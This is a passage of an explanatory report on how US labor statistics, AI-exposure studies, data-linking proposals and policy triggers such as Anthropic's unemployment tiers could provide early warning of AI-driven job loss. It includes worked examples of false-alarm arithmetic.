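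Layoffs come later because firms can often shrink by not replacing people who leave, which avoids severance pay and damage to morale. New claims for unemployment benefits should rise within weeks of layoffs. They are the fastest official statistic, published every Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday. They are limited as an early warning because people who have never had a job usually can't claim.

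The unemployment rate lags for a similar reason. It counts people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, so it leaves out a graduate who returns to college instead of looking for a job.

Labor's share of income would probably move last. It measures how much of the economy's income goes to workers instead of the owners of capital, and it would fall if firms produced as much with a smaller wage bill. But wages adjust slowly, and early in a recession profits often fall faster than pay, which raises labor's share. If a wave of job loss began during a downturn, labor's share could therefore rise before it fell.

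### Twelve signs of a transformed economy

Capital's share of income, which rises as labor's share falls, is one of 12 series that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab grades in its Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines the transformation as at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. One example is an economy where a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

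The lab started from six signs that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021 and kept three: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It dropped Nordhaus's ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. It would rise if firms accumulated machines before automation raised output much, and it might fall later if each machine produced far more. The lab then added series on output, interest rates, energy and supply chains.

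| Series | May 2026 | Update of July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain) | Neutral | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Capital's share of electronics spending, including suppliers | Neutral | Neutral |
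| The same share in the sector where it is highest | Neutral | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Strong |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Mild |

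In May, seven series showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall in May or July.

To grade a series, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019 and simulate how far it would normally move from its 2010 level. They then compare the latest one-year average with the simulations. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as evidence against it, and anything else as neutral.

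Because the tracker uses 2010 as its baseline, a series can be graded "strong" without having changed course. Suppose a share stood at 40 percent in 2010, has risen by 0.2 points a year since long before that, and typically strays 1.5 points from its trend. In 2026 it is 43.2 percent, more than two typical deviations above its 2010 level, so it is graded strong. The researchers chose this rule on purpose because they regard a persistent trend as evidence. But the tracker's notes describe both series with strong grades, capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends, which began well before chatbots.

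Some high grades would also appear by chance. If the 12 series had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about a fifth of them, or 2.4, would be above the 80th percentile at any time. Five were above it in May and six in July.

None of the tracker's series counts jobs. The lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to leading indicators, so the tracker is better suited to confirming a transformation than to warning of job losses. It could also miss a wave of job loss that hurt one group, such as office workers under 30, but was small relative to national income.

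### The statistics in November 2026

US payroll employment dropped by 6,000 in November, while the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs. Payrolls can shrink while the unemployment rate improves because the payroll count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households.

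A change of 6,000 jobs is far too small to interpret, because revisions to the monthly estimates can be much larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first estimated September's growth at 29,000 jobs. The Bureau raised that to 60,000 in the next release and cut it to 3,000 in December, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) called the November decline month-to-month noise.

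The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks. In November 2025, 62.5 percent of adults were working or looking for work and 59.6 percent had jobs, according to the compensation association WorldatWork. A year later the figures were 61.8 and 59.3 percent. The unemployment rate is 1 minus the second figure divided by the first, so

1 − 59.3 / 61.8 = 0.040.

If the share of adults in the labor force had stayed at its year-earlier level of 62.5 percent, with the employed share still at 59.3 percent, the unemployment rate would have been 1 − 59.3 / 62.5, or 5.1 percent. Many of the people no longer in the labor force probably retired, so the calculation doesn't show that AI or anything else pushed a full point's worth of people out of the job market. Berger doubts that the labor force is shrinking yet, and reports that the employed share of people of prime working age held steady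 at 80.7 percent. Still, the calculation shows how the headline rate could stay low during a wave of job loss if people stop looking for work.

The long-term share of unemployment is misleading in the opposite direction, because it can make the job market look worse when fewer people are unemployed. It was 28 percent in November 2026, up from 24.3 percent a year earlier, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026), in *美国长期失业人口达190万人 占失业人口28%*. The number of long-term unemployed was about 1.9 million both times, so the share rose because there were fewer other unemployed people.

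Unemployment claims show no sign of mass layoffs either. Weekly new claims were 206,000 in the figures published on September 10 and 194,000 in those published on October 22, 每日经济新闻 reported. Employers blamed AI for more than twice as many announced job cuts that year as in 2025.

Economists disagreed about what the November jobs report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics saw an economy near full employment, with few people left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw one stuck in a "low hire, low fire" state. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. Meanwhile, AI investment was helping manufacturing, which added 13,000 jobs.

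If a wave of job loss began with reduced hiring, its early stage would show weak hiring and few layoffs. An economy with almost no labor force growth would show the same pattern, and the monthly totals cannot distinguish the two.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to measure the jobs that employers never created. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present and estimated a white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million jobs.

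Irwin and Brown reported that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. That fall was observed, but the other 800,000 missing jobs are projected growth that never happened, so more than half of the estimate depends on where the researchers drew the trend line.

Small changes in the trend line's slope have a large effect on the gap. The gap equals about 4.7 percent of actual employment and has built up over nearly seven years. It would disappear if the normal annual growth rate of white-collar employment had been roughly 0.7 percentage points lower after 2019. A slowdown of that size is plausible for reasons unrelated to AI. More people born in the 1950s and 1960s have retired, and the labor force shrank by about a million over the past year, according to Rainey. A line that starts in 2005 also includes the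 deep recession of 2008 and the long recovery after it, and a line fitted only to the recovery could easily have a different slope.

Even a perfect trend line would not identify a cause, because the gap between white-collar employment and its past trend includes the effect of everything that has changed since 2019. The contrast with the rest of the economy rules out a slump that hit all jobs equally, but not one that hit software, finance and media hardest, as the rise in interest rates probably did. The decline began in the spring of 2023, so its timing raises the same doubt as in the ADP data.

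The estimate is a useful measure of disruption because it shows a loss that layoff counts and unemployment claims would miss. To attribute that loss to AI, researchers would have to show that the missing jobs are concentrated in firms or occupations that use AI more than others do.

### Separating AI from other causes

A recession would move almost every statistic in the first table. So to study AI's effects in particular, economists compare workers who are more exposed to AI with those who are less exposed, or compare today's changes with those that followed earlier technologies.

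The Budget Lab at Yale University did the latter. Its researchers measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, using an index of dissimilarity:

D = ½ × Σ |p(i, t) − p(i, 0)|,

where p(i, t) is occupation i's share of employment in month t and p(i, 0) is its share at the start. If three occupations go from 50, 30 and 20 percent of jobs to 46, 30 and 24 percent, D is ½ × (4 + 0 + 4), or 4 percent. That is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

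The researchers calculated the same index for the years after computers spread into offices in the 1980s and after the internet spread in the 1990s. In October 2025, they reported that the mix of occupations had changed only about 1 percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and that the recent shift was already under way in 2021. The index rises whether hospitals hire more nurses or insurers hire fewer clerks, so a high reading would show that the labor market was changing quickly but not why. A low reading is more informative because it would be unlikely if AI had already displaced a large part of the workforce.

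The lab's 2026 update also found little relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in its total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review of the evidence. A follow-up by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn found the same after adjusting for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations.

In their March 2026 study for Anthropic, the source of the earlier figures on AI's potential and actual use, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory scored each occupation by "observed exposure". This score counts the tasks that language models can do and that people actually use Claude for at work, with more weight on tasks that users hand over completely. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen systematically more among the most exposed quarter of workers than among workers with no measured exposure. This comparison removes the effect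 of a general recession but, like any measure of unemployment, it missed the fall in young people's job starts described earlier.

Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer if AI reduces entry-level hiring, but the evidence on them conflicts. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to examine unemployment from June to August 2026, which they thought might be the first summer with enough AI use at work to detect an effect. Graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu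 did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates of the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Broader statistics might not show these losses. A programmer who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the pay cut would not affect the unemployment rate, and losses among a few majors could disappear in an average of all graduates. Earnings by major may therefore be a more sensitive early warning than unemployment, although the data take longer to collect.

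The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll dashboard comes closest to combining timely data with a comparison of occupations by AI exposure, though the lab states that the dashboard measures a correlation, not a causal effect. In the October 21, 2026 version, employment among women aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT's release and by 5.4 percent over the past year, so the losses appeared to be accelerating.

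In the least exposed fifth, however, employment of women the same age had grown by 1.3 percent a year since the release but fell by 3.6 percent over the past year. Young women's jobs disappeared faster in the past year, but the gap between the two groups, the only part that could reflect exposure to AI, narrowed from 5.8 to 1.8 percentage points. For young men it narrowed from 5.2 to 4.2 points. One year is a short record, and the least exposed fifth of occupations provides only about 6 percent of the jobs in the sample, so a few large employers could account for part of the change.

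## What would a reliable early warning system need?

A government that watches these statistics has to decide how bad they must look before it acts. It will respond late to a real wave of job loss if it waits for overwhelming evidence, but it will waste money and try the public's patience with false alarms if it reacts to every weak month. No indicator avoids both mistakes, so the designers of a warning system need to know how often each would happen and how much harm it would do.

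### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a large wave of AI job loss starts in any given year. An indicator sounds an alarm in 80 percent of the years when a wave starts, but also in 10 percent of ordinary years. In 1,000 such years there would be 50 waves, and the indicator would catch 40 of them. The 950 ordinary years would bring 95 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a real wave is therefore

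40 / (40 + 95) = 0.30, or 30 percent.

Most alarms are false because ordinary years are 19 times as common as years with a wave. The indicator is still useful, since an alarm raises the estimated chance of a wave from 5 to 30 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 percent.

A second indicator that is just as accurate helps a great deal, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's.

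| What sounds | Years with a wave (of 50) | Ordinary years (of 950) | Chance of a wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarms | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Only one of the two | 16 | 171 | 9% |
| Neither | 2 | 769.5 | 0.3% |

A government that acts only when both alarms sound will rarely respond to a false alarm, but it will miss 18 of the 50 waves. If it acts when either alarm sounds, it will miss only two waves but respond to about 180 false alarms.

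The benefit of a second indicator disappears if the same events cause both indicators' mistakes. Suppose all 95 false alarms happen in recessions, and both indicators sound each time. The second indicator then removes eight correct alarms and no false ones, so the chance of a wave when both sound is 32 / (32 + 95), or 25 percent, compared with 30 percent from one indicator alone.

Real inputs for this calculation are hard to find. Past data can show how often an indicator would have raised a false alarm in ordinary years, but not how often it would detect a wave of AI job loss, because none has happened. The 5 percent starting chance is a judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 1 percent, one alarm would mean only a 7 percent chance of a wave, and if it were 10 percent, a 47 percent chance.

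Whether a 30 percent chance is enough depends on the response. Let B be the harm that an early response would prevent in a real wave, and C its cost if no wave comes. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of a wave, p, satisfies

p > C / (B + C).

If extra staff for unemployment offices would cost $1 billion and prevent $9 billion of harm beyond that cost, a 10 percent chance of the harm is enough to justify hiring them, so a single alarm is sufficient. If a rule that slows the use of AI would cost $50 billion and prevent $50 billion of harm beyond that cost, the chance must exceed 50 percent, which takes both alarms. A warning system therefore needs several thresholds, with lower ones for responses that cost less relative to the harm they prevent.

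### Recessions set off the same alarms

A recession is the most likely reason for two indicators to give a false alarm at the same time, because it cuts job postings and junior hiring and raises unemployment claims, just as a wave of AI job loss would. The United States has had four recessions since 1990.

Firms may also automate most during recessions, so job losses from the two causes could coincide. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an October 2026 analysis by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady in expansions but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Their employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five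 years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. If a recession raised unemployment from 4 to 7 percent, that pattern would imply an extra loss of about 12 percent in such occupations.

Goldman's forecast that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers comes from scaling up past effects. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, 赵's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that each 1 percent gain in productivity from new technology had raised total separations by 0.5 to 0.6 percent of jobs and lowered hiring by about 0.2 percent. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent, which gives a 9 percent loss from separations (15 × 0.6) and a further 3 percent loss from slower hiring (15 × 0.2). Both calculations assume that a 15 percent gain would have 15 times the effect of a 1 percent gain.

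The 25 occupations are also an extreme sample, because Goldman picked the jobs that technology had hit hardest, such as photo processing and proofreading. Employment in them fell by an average of 25 percent in five years. The evidence that automation speeds up in recessions comes from only a few downturns, and routine jobs may also disappear in recessions because they are common in the industries most hurt by weak demand.

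In 17 of the 25 occupations in Goldman's sample, rising separations accounted for more of the decline than falling hiring did. Recent studies of AI have mostly found that falling hiring matters more. This may be because Goldman studied whole occupations in decline, while AI has so far arrived in a fairly healthy job market where firms can shrink slowly. A system that tracks only hiring might therefore give a good early signal now but miss a sudden rise in layoffs once a recession starts.

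Today's low layoffs are consistent with two very different forecasts. In Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Goldman's economists expect one more year of little hiring and little firing before AI displaces more people. The article also describes the view of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" whose users will spend more time checking and supervising work. The two forecasts would differ most clearly in a recession, when AI's effect would also be hardest to separate from other causes.

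### Comparing firms in the same slump

Comparing firms within an industry might separate AI's effect on jobs from a recession's, which national totals can't do. Suppose demand for insurance falls, and over a year insurers that use AI heavily cut staff by 12 percent while those that use little AI cut staff by 8 percent. Both groups face the same slump, so AI may explain the additional 4 percentage points.

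It may also be that the heavy users always cut more in bad times. Future Copilot buyers, for instance, slowed their hiring more than other firms did in 2022. Researchers can check this against an earlier downturn, before either group had AI. If the same firms cut 9 and 6 percent then, the estimate becomes

(−12 + 8) − (−9 + 6) = −4 + 3 = −1.

AI then accounts for one point rather than four. This works only if the earlier downturn resembles the new one. The 2020 recession was mostly due to a pandemic, and many of today's firms did not exist in 2008. The comparison would also miss business stealing.

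Hiring in the recovery can also help show whether AI or the recession caused the job losses. A firm that cut staff because sales were weak will usually rehire when sales return, but a firm that automated the work has less reason to. Suppose firms with little AI go from 100 staff to 90 in the recession and back to 100 afterward, while heavy users go from 100 to 88 and recover only to 91. The gap grows from two jobs to nine. This evidence comes too late for a warning, but it could help a government decide whether to make temporary support permanent.

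Researchers could also adapt the design that used the timing of Copilot contract reviews. A firm whose review fell just before a recession would enter it with newer AI tools than a similar firm whose review came just after. For any of these designs, researchers need data on who uses AI, collected before the recession begins. Afterward, some firms may misremember when they started using AI, and others may have closed.

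Comparing whole industries is easier but gives weaker evidence. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported a later Goldman note that found weaker job growth and higher unemployment in non-manufacturing industries that use more AI. Both links were statistically significant, but the industries that use AI most, such as information and finance, are also sensitive to interest rates, which could explain some of the difference.

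### Linking the records

Linking surveys of AI use to payroll records would be the most useful single improvement. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, urged the government to link business surveys to data on actual hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

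She also asked for occupations to be added to the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. Those records generally show who worked for whom and how much they earned, but not what they did. If an insurer replaced 20 clerks with 15 nurses, its wage records would show five fewer workers but not the change in occupations. With occupations included, researchers could see that clerical work had shrunk. They could also follow the clerks into their next jobs. This would help supply the quarterly data on moves between occupations that Manning (2025), a researcher on AI and work, had proposed to the government.

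Wage records cover nearly all employees but arrive quarterly and late. Monthly records from private payroll companies arrive sooner but cover only those companies' clients. A warning system could use payroll records to raise an alarm and wage records to check it a few months later.

Usage data from AI companies would show how intensively people use AI and how much work they hand over to it completely. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that the Foundation for American Innovation also published in December 2025, proposes that the US Labor Department negotiate access to this data. The department was then planning an AI Workforce Research Hub, which President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for in July 2025. The paper suggests that the hub collect anonymized usage statistics from AI developers and data on jobs, pay and hiring from firms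 such as ADP and LinkedIn. It also proposes adding questions on AI use to the government's monthly household survey and on AI spending to an annual business survey. A committee of outside economists would analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts, which could supply the starting probability for the false-alarm calculation.

The proposal would link AI usage to employment by occupation, so it would share the main weakness of the earlier occupation studies. The hub could avoid that by also matching AI use to individual employers.

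Relying on data that are easy to get may also give misleading results, a problem Brookings calls "streetlamp bias". For example, a system built on payroll records and job postings would miss freelancers. Palagashvili asked for a timely measure of new solo businesses, which would cover part of that gap.

### What governments have built so far

The Labor Department first planned to open the hub in January 2026, according to its blog post *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*. In late April, its chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said the hub would launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The department's *AI workforce hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data, but in July 2026 it still described the hub's work in the future tense. The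 hub does not appear to have released any data to the public by early December.

The partner list covers only part of what the GovAI paper recommended. It includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, LinkedIn and Indeed, but not Anthropic, xAI, ADP or Revelio Labs. ADP, Revelio and Anthropic are the most important omissions, because the main American studies rely on their data. The hub has other useful partners, such as Ramp and the payroll software company UKG. Even if partners promise to share data, the department may not be able to match one company's records to another's.

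Other efforts cover smaller parts of the problem. *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses* (Moon, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had started a tracker with the state's employment department in June 2026. The UK government has published an assessment that ranks jobs by how easily AI could replace them, but it describes the rankings as indicative. They help show where to look, but not when to raise an alarm. Denmark has the linked records that a warning system needs, though researchers there have mainly used them to study effects after the fact.

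Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, want to require monitoring by law. Their AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks introduced in December 2025, would require the Labor Department to set up the research hub, track how workers move between jobs that AI affects, and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI can automate. Companies could choose whether to share data on their use of AI, but would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. In February 2026, AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, listed the bill as proposed but not enacted. The bill had a subcommittee hearing in July and appears to be still pending in December. Like the Hawley and Warner bill on layoff reports, it will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

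### Tying policy to the unemployment rate

Better monitoring is of little use unless people have agreed how to respond to a warning. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) proposes responses for three levels of US unemployment.

| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for more Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
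| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, payments for basic needs, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes and universal basic income among the options to study |

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is widely understood and regularly measured. It advises governments to also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income. It wants a small government unit to track AI's effects by industry and flag early signals.

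The unemployment rate is a late trigger. From November's 4 percent, reaching 10 percent would take roughly ten million more unemployed people.

A rise in unemployment can also trigger an alarm before the rate is high. The economist Claudia Sahm's rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The rule would trigger long before unemployment reached 10 percent, but it can be wrong. It signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, and none followed.

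Neither kind of trigger identifies AI as the cause. U.S. unemployment has reached 10 percent in three downturns since 1980, none caused by AI. This hardly matters for unemployment benefits, which people need in any recession, but it matters a lot for Anthropic's suggestion that governments might manage how fast firms displace workers. In an ordinary recession, such rules could burden firms without saving many jobs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because it sells AI to those firms and its plan would not limit the pace of displacement until Tier 2.

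The federal program that extends unemployment benefits shows why the details of a trigger matter. Since 1970 it has lengthened benefits in states with high unemployment, but Anthropic notes that its triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests a trigger that works automatically and in the same way in every state.

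### Should governments wait for proof?

The best argument for waiting is that the right response depends on the cause. Lower interest rates can bring back jobs lost to weak demand, but probably not jobs that software now does. Equitable Growth argues that to design effective programs, policymakers need to know how much job loss AI adoption causes. Anthropic warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could backfire if the fall in demand for labor is lasting, because they might entrench the link between income and employment when governments could need to loosen it.

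There is also little displacement to respond to yet. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, wrote that the company's research did not find a significant effect of AI on the US labor market, Fortune (2026) reported in July. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology and called for wage insurance and universal basic income. The two positions are compatible because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei a possible future.

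Proof could take years, however. The estimated effect of Copilot on hiring would take about two years to show up in headcount, and researchers would need more time to rule out other causes. Delay also harms people who lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over are worst affected.

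Some measures work only if they start early. Anthropic wants to expand the investment accounts before job losses are visible because they take time to grow. An account with $1,000 that earns 5 percent a year is worth about $1,100 after two years and $1,630 after ten. Even $1,630 would not replace a lost salary for long, so Anthropic proposes combining the accounts with income support.

Other measures would be worthwhile whatever effect AI has on jobs. Many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that struggled with the surge in claims in 2020, and faster systems would help in any recession. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) describes Rachel Lipson's case for helping early-career workers even if AI's effect on jobs proves limited. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former House speaker Paul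 Ryan, is drafting policies for several possible futures.

Proof that AI is causing job losses matters most for measures aimed at AI itself, such as taxes on its use or limits on how fast firms replace staff. If AI is not the cause, these measures would raise costs and slow useful technology without fixing the real problem. A government could extend benefits at the first warning, whatever the cause, but limit AI only if linked records showed that firms using it were cutting more jobs than similar firms in the same slump. It would need to start collecting those records while unemployment is still low.
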